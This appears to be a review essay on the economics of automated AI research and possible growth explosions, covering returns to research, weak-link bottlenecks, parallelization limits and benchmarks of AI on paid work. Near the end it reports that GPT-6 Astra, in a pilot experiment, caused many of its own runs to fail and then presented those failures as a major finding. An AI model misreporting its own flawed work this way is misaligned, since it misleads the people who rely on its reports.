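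In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to estimate the returns to research effort. If progress has been steady, the returns equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that research effort, including staff and computing power for experiments, has roughly tripled every year. Efficiency has also tripled every year according to the estimate they use, so the returns equal 1.

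They list several other estimates of software progress. Dividing each by the same growth in research effort gives very different returns.

| Estimate of progress in training efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied r_S |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of language models, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of language models, largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training of language models, the estimate used | 3 times | 1.0 |
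| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

With the lowest of these, the network model would need about 10 per cent automation outside software before growth exploded, while with the highest, automating software alone would be far more than enough. The hardware estimate rests on a longer history, but past improvements in chips also came from a large physical industry, so automating the designers' work would speed up only part of what produced them.

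The software figures may be too high for this purpose. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from a period when computing power grew very quickly. Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have depended on the extra chips, and returns would be lower if the number of chips grew slowly. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently companies train AI, while the number of AI workers depends on how efficiently they run it. Nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two.

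Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem with computing power, in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to exploit it. AI would then stop improving soon after companies stopped enlarging their training runs, no matter how good the algorithms got. In that case, automated software research could not produce explosive progress on fixed hardware, and any explosive growth in the network model would have to come from its hardware and production terms.

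Recent measurements show that algorithms have improved faster at large scales. But companies that expected to have many more chips each year had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well without more chips. If chips became scarce, automated researchers might look for such algorithms and find them. Historical data can't settle whether they would, because companies have never had to improve AI on a fixed supply of chips.

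Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

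Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was below the threshold on average over that period but getting stronger. Self-reports of this kind probably overstate the gain, which supports the conclusion that the loop was below the threshold. But that conclusion also depends on the return to research. If the return is 2.1, the highest figure in the table, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and even a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues admit that they have almost no direct evidence on how an additional point changes research productivity. AI companies could supply some by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

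### Accelerating narrow abilities without broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues model the first of the three gaps directly by splitting AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce economic output. Only the narrow abilities appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress, so AI research could keep speeding up while AI got no better at anything else.

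For broad abilities to accelerate too, the condition needs another term, called a superelasticity, which measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad abilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up further algorithmic progress by 1.2 per cent. This is above the threshold of 1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Broad abilities also accelerate if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency helps them as much as the last. But if the benefit falls by more than 13 per cent with each doubling, their growth slows down while algorithmic progress keeps accelerating.

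This comes closer to a spillover parameter than anything in the network model, but nobody has measured it. When Cunningham and colleagues treat ability as a single quantity, their best guess is that the superelasticity is near zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen fairly evenly with each tenfold increase in training computation. That is some evidence against a sudden collapse in the benefit. However, the index is built from benchmarks, and the worry is about work that benchmarks represent badly. The scores also all come from a period when companies were paying for new data in many fields while improving their algorithms.

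Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to favour work whose results a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. Mathematics has since fit this expectation well, with AI proving or disproving a long list of famous conjectures in 2026. This shows that a narrow acceleration can extend beyond AI research, but not that it will reach fields whose results a computer can't check.

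Ord reaches a similar view from the mathematics. He argues that equations of this kind describe a growing supply of AI labour and leave out the growth of intelligence. One measure of AI can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. For example, an AI with unlimited effective compute might solve every problem whose answer can be cleanly graded and still be worse than people at other problems. The date of the singularity would then only be when AI finished the gradable problems.

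Even within AI research, progress could be too narrow to last. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and automated researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computation falls by only about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

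A narrow system might also become general on its own. They give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to learn from very few examples and to keep learning on the job, which could let it learn other professions quickly. This is probably the best argument for a large spillover from AI research, because it requires only that a general learning method exists and that automated researchers can find it with the feedback they have, even if skill at AI research doesn't resemble skill at law.

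Money also links AI progress to the rest of the economy. In the network model, AI has to raise the world's output before there is more to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same loop can run inside one company, whose revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data even if world output hardly changes. Investors have funded much of the spending so far because they expect automation to follow. While they are willing to do so, companies can buy the chips before AI has automated 5 per cent of any kind of work outside software. If AI then failed to spread to other work, that funding would be hard to sustain.

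### The time each round takes

In the network model, better software adds AI labour, which speeds up research, with no delay at either step. In practice, improvements take time to develop and deploy. Ord calls the length of one cycle of this feedback loop its generation time, and shows that whether a singularity occurs depends more on generation time than on the size of the gains.

His argument starts from the fact that a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. If every round of improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, so AI capabilities are still finite at the end of the year, however much each round adds. A singularity requires rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shorten fast enough, because their total never exceeds two years, but with rounds of 1, 1/2,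 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even a small fixed gain per round leads to a singularity.

Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, with a singularity after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings are unchanged, and the chips are 32 times as fast after almost four years. The limit prevents a singularity, but chip speed still doubles every month from then on, which is about 4,000-fold a year.

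Ord's argument undermines the use of a singularity date as a forecast, including the six years in the network model, but it gives no reason to expect a gentle takeoff. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over research, settle at a very fast exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress each year.

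It also affects which term in the explosion condition can take effect in time. Ord estimates that a round takes seconds for the software tools around a model, months for its initial training and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. New chip designs for existing factories would come sooner, but companies would still have to make the chips. Hardware research contributes most of what raises the network model's value above 1, and its feedback loop is among the slowest. With realistic delays, the model might give the same long-run result but quite different results over the first six years.

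Ord also warns that returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion but can't prove that one will continue, because the returns may change beyond that range. Measurements near the threshold are too rough to distinguish between the possible futures. For example, estimates for software research run from 0.4 to 2.1.

### Using millions of AI researchers at once

The network model assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers are already at work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold without limit. A factory making robots could not double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring every engineer in the world. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, try them out and build on the results, and some of these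 steps can't start until others are finished.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work among many researchers and combining their results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and systems for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any time, either the number of researchers or this technology limits how much useful research gets done.

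What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, though a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

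Past returns can't distinguish between these cases. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so the historical data are little help in predicting what happens when researchers are plentiful. In his model, returns below 1 still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but returns above 1 no longer guarantee one. The software-only entries above 1 in the earlier table therefore don't guarantee an explosion either.

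AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, and he still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when adding more agents stops helping.

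Parallelization limits reduce the gains from adding researchers, but automated research could still speed up in other ways, such as through AI with better research taste or teams of AI systems that think less alike than today's copies do. Those improvements would also be more likely than adding researchers to produce AI that can do new kinds of work. The network model leaves them out, because better software in that model only adds AI workers for tasks that AI already does.

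## What happens if some tasks stay with people

In the network model, growth can explode while people still do 95 per cent of the work outside software, but this result depends on setting the elasticity of substitution to 1. Most economists who model automation choose a lower value. With a lower value, a task that only people can do limits total output however much AI there is, so growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

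### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) gave this argument the form that many later models use. It starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may therefore be held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

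Economists call such tasks weak links. In the model that Aghion and colleagues built, machines do the automated tasks, people do the others, and output needs all of them. With A for AI labour, H for human labour, f for the share of tasks that AI does and θ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the formula is

effective labour = [f^(1/θ) × A^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) × H^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

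As θ approaches 1, this turns into the simpler formula used so far, apart from a constant. At an elasticity of one half it becomes

effective labour = 1 / (f²/A + (1−f)²/H)

Suppose AI does half of the tasks and A equals H. The two terms in the denominator are then equal, and 1 per cent more AI labour raises effective labour by 0.5 per cent. If AI labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the first term almost disappears and effective labour roughly doubles. Another 1 per cent increase in AI labour then raises effective labour by only about 0.01 per cent. To bring that gain back to 0.5 per cent, AI would have to do about 91 per cent of the tasks, and effective labour would then be thirty times its starting level.

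At an elasticity of 1, the response always equals the automation share, so Davidson and colleagues (2026) could use that share in their condition for explosive growth. They also consider elasticities below 1, where the condition uses the response instead, and the response shrinks towards zero unless AI keeps taking over tasks.

The response can start shrinking almost at once. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector, above the 13 per cent needed for growth to accelerate in the network model, and each task gets the same amount of labour, so that the response also starts at 0.2. If θ is one half, the response falls below 0.13 once AI labour has grown by about two thirds. Growth then stops accelerating unless AI has taken over more tasks by that point.

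### How fast the human share has to shrink

The response stays constant only if

f/(1−f) grows in proportion to (A/H)^(1−θ)

Once AI does most tasks, the share of tasks that only people can do has to fall at 1−θ times the growth rate of AI labour per person. Each doubling of AI labour per person then requires a 29 per cent cut in that share if θ is 0.5, or a 38 per cent cut if θ is 0.3. The table shows the automation share needed to keep the response at 0.5.

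| AI labour per unit of human labour | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 72% | 91% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 94% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A loop with high returns to research could keep accelerating with a response below 0.5. That would lower the shares in the table, but the human share would still have to shrink at the same rate in the long run.

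This condition explains how automation could go on for two centuries without making growth accelerate. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If that fraction is 1 per cent and θ is one half, the economy settles into growing 2 per cent a year. The stock of machines grows at the same pace as the economy, so the steady loss of human tasks is just enough to hold the response constant. In their simulation, machines eventually do nearly everything, but only about a third of all income comes from them because the few tasks left to people have become so valuable.

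### If AI never learns some tasks

If some tasks stay with people for good, f stops rising and the response heads to zero. Effective labour then can't exceed

H / (1−f)^(1/(1−θ))

however much AI there is. The next table gives this ceiling as a multiple of the human workforce.

| Share of tasks that stay with people | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 25 | 10 |
| 5% | 400 | 72 |
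| 1% | 10,000 | 720 |

A permanent weak link rules out a singularity but may still allow an enormous increase in output. If AI can't do 5 per cent of tasks, an economy could grow explosively for years before it approached the ceiling. However, the table assumes that everyone AI displaces moves to the remaining tasks and does them as well as the people already there. If those tasks were surgery and electrical work, the ceiling would be much lower until displaced workers learned to do them.

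The ceiling also applies only to output, not to AI's other effects. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers forward, because production requires every link in the chain, while breaking one link is enough to do great damage. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering but ordinary at everything else might add little to output, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system.

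### Estimates from seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a weak-link model to the US economy. They set the elasticity at 0.3, partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour usually find values well below 1. They also note that the share of US business income that pays for computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since the dot-com boom, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

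According to their estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

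The spillover assumption matters because if progress stays in the tasks where it starts, the tasks left to people will limit output. Even if machines had become infinitely good at the tasks they did in 1950, output would still have been limited by how much people could do of everything else.

The 87 per cent figure is fragile, though. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result mostly disappears. The estimates also changed between drafts. The smallest gap in any sector was 5 points in the abstract that Marginal Revolution (2026) posted in February, and is 3 in the March version.

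Jones and Tonetti then consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. Output would rise by just under 20 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 50 per cent at 0.5. These figures assume that the displaced workers do no other work and that everyone else stays in their current job. If the displaced workers instead doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, output would rise by about 48 per cent at 0.3 and would double at 0.5. In either case, infinite cognitive labour would raise output by less than a few decades of ordinary growth would, at least until it led to more machines or the automation of other work.

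### Simulated growth paths

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti assume that each new idea raises the productivity of machines by the same proportion on every task. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and tasks differ in how far machines have to improve before that happens. Davidson's takeoff model also places tasks on a single scale, but it uses effective compute instead of the cost of machines.

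In one version, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060.

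Jones and Tonetti run each version with three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people keep a share that shrinks towards zero, or people keep 3 per cent forever. If people keep 3 per cent, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. At the slow private business pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If automation is fast, whether AI can ever do the last 3 per cent of tasks becomes decisive within a few decades.

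Much of the argument about these results is therefore about speed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. In *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Growth is 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses.

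The simulation can't show what happens when AI research is automated first, because research in it uses ordinary output, as in GATE, and so is automated at the same pace as everything else. Even the fast version describes an economy that behaves like the computer industry did from 1987 to 2017, when people did the research.

### Whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask whether there is a hardest task. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, ideally measured by the computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, an automation index rises exponentially, and machines can do every task whose complexity is below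 it.

In their view, new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. For example, writing prompts for an AI was a new job, but people had always been able to define a goal, draft a text, read the reply and decide whether to try again. This is a fuller answer than Davidson's to the objection that automation creates work that AI can't yet do.

If the complexity of tasks has an upper limit, the index eventually passes it and machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh take this possibility seriously because the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. If there is no limit, some tasks always stay with people. Society may also want people to keep some tasks, such as those of judges or priests.

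Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", complexity has no limit and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages keep rising at about their historical pace.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity has a limit and full automation takes 20 years.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, it takes 5 years. Growth in the AGI scenarios is about ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
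- In the last scenario, AI automates a large group of tasks quickly, perhaps most cognitive work, and then faces a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse and later recover.

The recovery in the last scenario shows when the remaining human tasks hold output back. Suppose there are 100 units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, and AI can do 99.5 per cent of tasks. If everyone worked on the other 0.5 per cent, each of those tasks would get about twice as much labour as each automated one. It makes more sense for some people to keep doing work that AI could also do. One more AI worker then adds exactly as much as one more person, so the human tasks are not a bottleneck and the economy behaves as if AI could do everything. But if AI labour grows another hundredfold, the human tasks become a bottleneck again, and human work regains its high value. To avoid the bottleneck, AI must be able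 to do 99 per cent of tasks before the increase and 99.99 per cent after it.

The distinction between limited and unlimited complexity matters less over a decade than in the long run. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks above a given level of complexity I is proportional to I^(−a), where a small a means a long tail of very hard tasks. If the level up to which tasks are automated grows at a rate g, the share left to people shrinks at the rate a × g. A long tail therefore has the same effect as slow automation. The condition in Korinek and Suh's current abstract is accordingly about speed: there is always enough work for people if automation is slow enough. Even if complexity is limited, the economy could remain short of full automation for decades if many tasks lay just below the limit.

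Korinek and Suh choose how fast the index grows, and automated AI researchers do not raise it. Their model can therefore show how a given speed of automation affects growth and wages, but not whether automating AI research would produce that speed.

### Automating production and automating research

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek find that, of the two kinds of automation, automating production is the more dependable route to fast growth. If machines can do all the work of making machines, they can multiply without human labour. Growth then speeds up greatly even if technology stays the same, and if technology also improves, the growth rate keeps rising. Scarce land and minerals would slow this growth, but natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, so Trammell and Korinek don't expect them to prevent a large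 acceleration soon.

If AI automates only research and people are still needed in production, the result is less certain because it depends on the returns to research. If returns are about a third, as in the network model's general research sector, automating research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With a population growing at 1 per cent a year, growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent. Growth could be explosive if returns are higher, as they seem to be in software and hardware.

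However, progress could be rapid for a time before growth settles down. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling every ten months.

### Can AI researchers remove the bottleneck themselves?

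The best reply to the weak-link argument relies on the burst. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines able to do every production task are possible in principle, so faster research should bring them sooner. If research speeds up for long enough to produce such machines, automating production then makes the acceleration permanent. Aschenbrenner likewise expects automated engineers to solve the remaining bottlenecks.

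The reply is right that a model with fixed automation shares can't refute him. People who invoke weak links often treat the list of human tasks as given, but the dispute is over how quickly automated researchers would shorten it. The reply does not show that they would shorten it quickly enough. It relies on the spillover assumption, and the speed condition determines how much progress has to carry over to other work.

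Suppose AI labour grows tenfold in a year. To keep the response from falling, AI would have to take over 68 per cent of the remaining human tasks that year if θ is 0.5, and 80 per cent if θ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year in US private business, and 4.2 per cent in the computer industry. Machines improved far more slowly in the decades they studied, so these rates don't predict how fast AI will automate tasks. But they do show that automation outside AI research would have to accelerate nearly as much as the research itself.

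How AI labour grows also matters. If automated researchers halve the cost of running an AI, the number of AI workers doubles, but they can still do only the same tasks. The share of tasks that must be automated to keep the response constant rises, while the actual share doesn't change. Efficiency improvements therefore tighten the bottleneck, and only capability improvements can loosen it. A software intelligence explosion that mostly made AI cheaper would run into the weak links sooner than a slower one that enabled AI to do new kinds of work.

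If AI does all of software research, no human task is left there to slow it down, and software can keep improving while the rest of the economy lags behind. But chip design, chip production and the economic output that pays for them each include tasks that can slow progress if people still have to do them. The more the acceleration relies on these areas, the more of their tasks AI has to learn.

Trammell and Korinek themselves give a reason AI might learn these tasks slowly. Better technology may require information that comes only from doing the work, such as what a nurse or a site manager picks up on the job. The size of the economy that generates this information would then limit research, however many virtual researchers there were. Patel makes a similar argument about data from human experts.

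They also describe a force that works in the other direction. As the rest of the economy grows, weak links become more expensive, so there is more to gain from automating them. If someone can build a machine for a task at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if machines never get any better. This is a good reason to expect full automation in the end, if machines for the last tasks are possible, but not a way to predict when it will happen.

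*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute by economists from both sides of this literature, leaves the question open. Its model uses an elasticity of one half and takes the pace of automation as an input. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Faster research contributes hardly any of this growth. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and its benefits take decades to build up.

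New ideas in this model make people more productive, but don't automate any of their tasks. Korinek and colleagues say that the gains from AI improving itself are effectively "hard-coded" into the scenarios, through the assumed gain on each task that AI takes on. For this reason, they think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. Users of the model can set a faster or slower pace of automation, depending on how quickly they expect automated AI research to lead to the automation of other work.

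## How far other skills trail AI research, and what would close the gap

One way to choose that pace is to look at how quickly AI has improved at different kinds of work so far. The most direct comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR normally uses software and research tasks to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. For this comparison, it used nine existing benchmarks that had published scores and some information on how long the tasks take people. It fitted a curve to each benchmark in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed that task length affects success as much as in its own software tests, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

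| Kind of work | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | about the same |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | not comparable | about 20 months |

METR puts computer use about two years behind. The time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter, so it needs between five and six doublings to catch up, which would take just under two years at four months each. Part of the lag may have come from poor tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its developers. If the horizon for driving doubles every 20 months while another skill's doubles every four, the gap between them grows every year, so no fixed lag describes it.

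METR found no kind of work in which the exponential trend was flattening. But benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on, and people may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, need skills that hardly appear in the nine benchmarks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a skill whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's would trail it by more than three years.

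These figures are now old, and the test can no longer reliably measure the leading skills. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that software horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Computer use has improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer computer-use benchmark, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people, so they don't show whether the two-year lag has closed.

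### Whether abilities rise together

AI models' abilities rise together. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, using models tested on several of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is. It has also compared how the same models rank on pairs of benchmarks, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

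Much of this agreement comes from the passage of time. A 2025 model outscores a 2019 one on almost any test, so benchmark scores across many years of models tend to be correlated whatever the benchmarks measure. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged two to sixteen because both increase with age, even though growing taller doesn't teach a child new words.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the common trend. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives similar positive weights to many kinds of benchmarks. The second is only borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they are good at operating software on their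 own but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were Claude models, and the five lowest were from OpenAI.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because companies have the money and customers to work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though companies might spend this much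 even if the resulting skills transfer well.

In a takeoff model, the exponent s measures how far software gains carry over to other skills. If the link between skills is deep, automated researchers who improve AI at their own job also improve it at law, and s is near 1. If the link is contingent, s could be close to zero. In that case, every past chart shows law and coding improving side by side because ordinary progress included a great deal of spending on law.

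Studies disagree about how many separate abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* lists a 2023 study that found three factors, another that found one, and an Epoch AI analysis that found two. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the set of models that researchers test.

Differences like the one Epoch AI found persisted in autumn 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the scales are comparable, Astra's six-point difference is more than a third of what Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first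 overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but was weak at software engineering. A company can therefore lead in most fields and trail in the one that matters most for automating its own work. Still, both companies' models have improved enormously at both subjects, so these differences amount to months of progress, and they are weak evidence about fields that neither company works on.

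An AI company could measure s much more directly. It could train models on identical data with the algorithms of 2024 and of 2026, and find how much computation each set of algorithms needs to reach a given standard in coding and in law. If the newer algorithms cut the requirement a hundredfold for coding and tenfold for law, s for law would be 0.5. Because the data is the same, none of the gain could come from lawyers' corrections or purchased examples. The test would miss algorithms that help only by making a new kind of data usable, and a lot of recent progress has come from such algorithms. But it would give a measurement instead of a guess, and a company that kept its old training code could run it at small scale.

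### Tests of paid work

Researchers have also built tests from work that somebody would pay for. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
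| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Surroundings | Only the files needed | Many irrelevant files | Only the files needed |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Length is not all that makes tasks hard. Models do far better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though APEX-Agents tasks take people less time. Different scoring explains some of this gap, since experts compare an AI's work with a person's in GDPval, while an AI checks APEX-Agents answers against a list of facts. But APEX-Agents also places each task among other clients' documents and half-finished projects, and uses tasks chosen because models found them difficult. A time horizon measured on tidy tasks would be a poor guide to how models do on messy ones.

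The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, such as building a 3D model of a pair of earbuds from photographs and animating its features. A project counts as automated if judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from July 2026 of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The previous best was 4.17 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

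Scores rose quickly from a low base, though the newer models also had better software around them. The early scores probably understated what models could do, because agents had only an hour per project and worked on Linux, where programs like Photoshop don't run. So some of the lag in design work came from inadequate tools, which a few engineers could fix.

GDPval is a benchmark of professional tasks that hundreds of experts helped to make, and Epoch AI considered it the best candidate for an early indicator of job automation. Models were beating people on it soon after its release, but people still hold the jobs it samples. Its tasks come with complete instructions and everything needed to do them, whereas much of a professional's job is finding out what the client wants and which files matter. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored perfectly, workers would move to delegating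 tasks and checking the results, much as programmers have with coding agents.

Epoch AI then tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by the standard they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and every task would have gone back for revision. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, and then presented the failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

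The next round, in November, included the two models at the top of the Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on the index. Two Claude models reached the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

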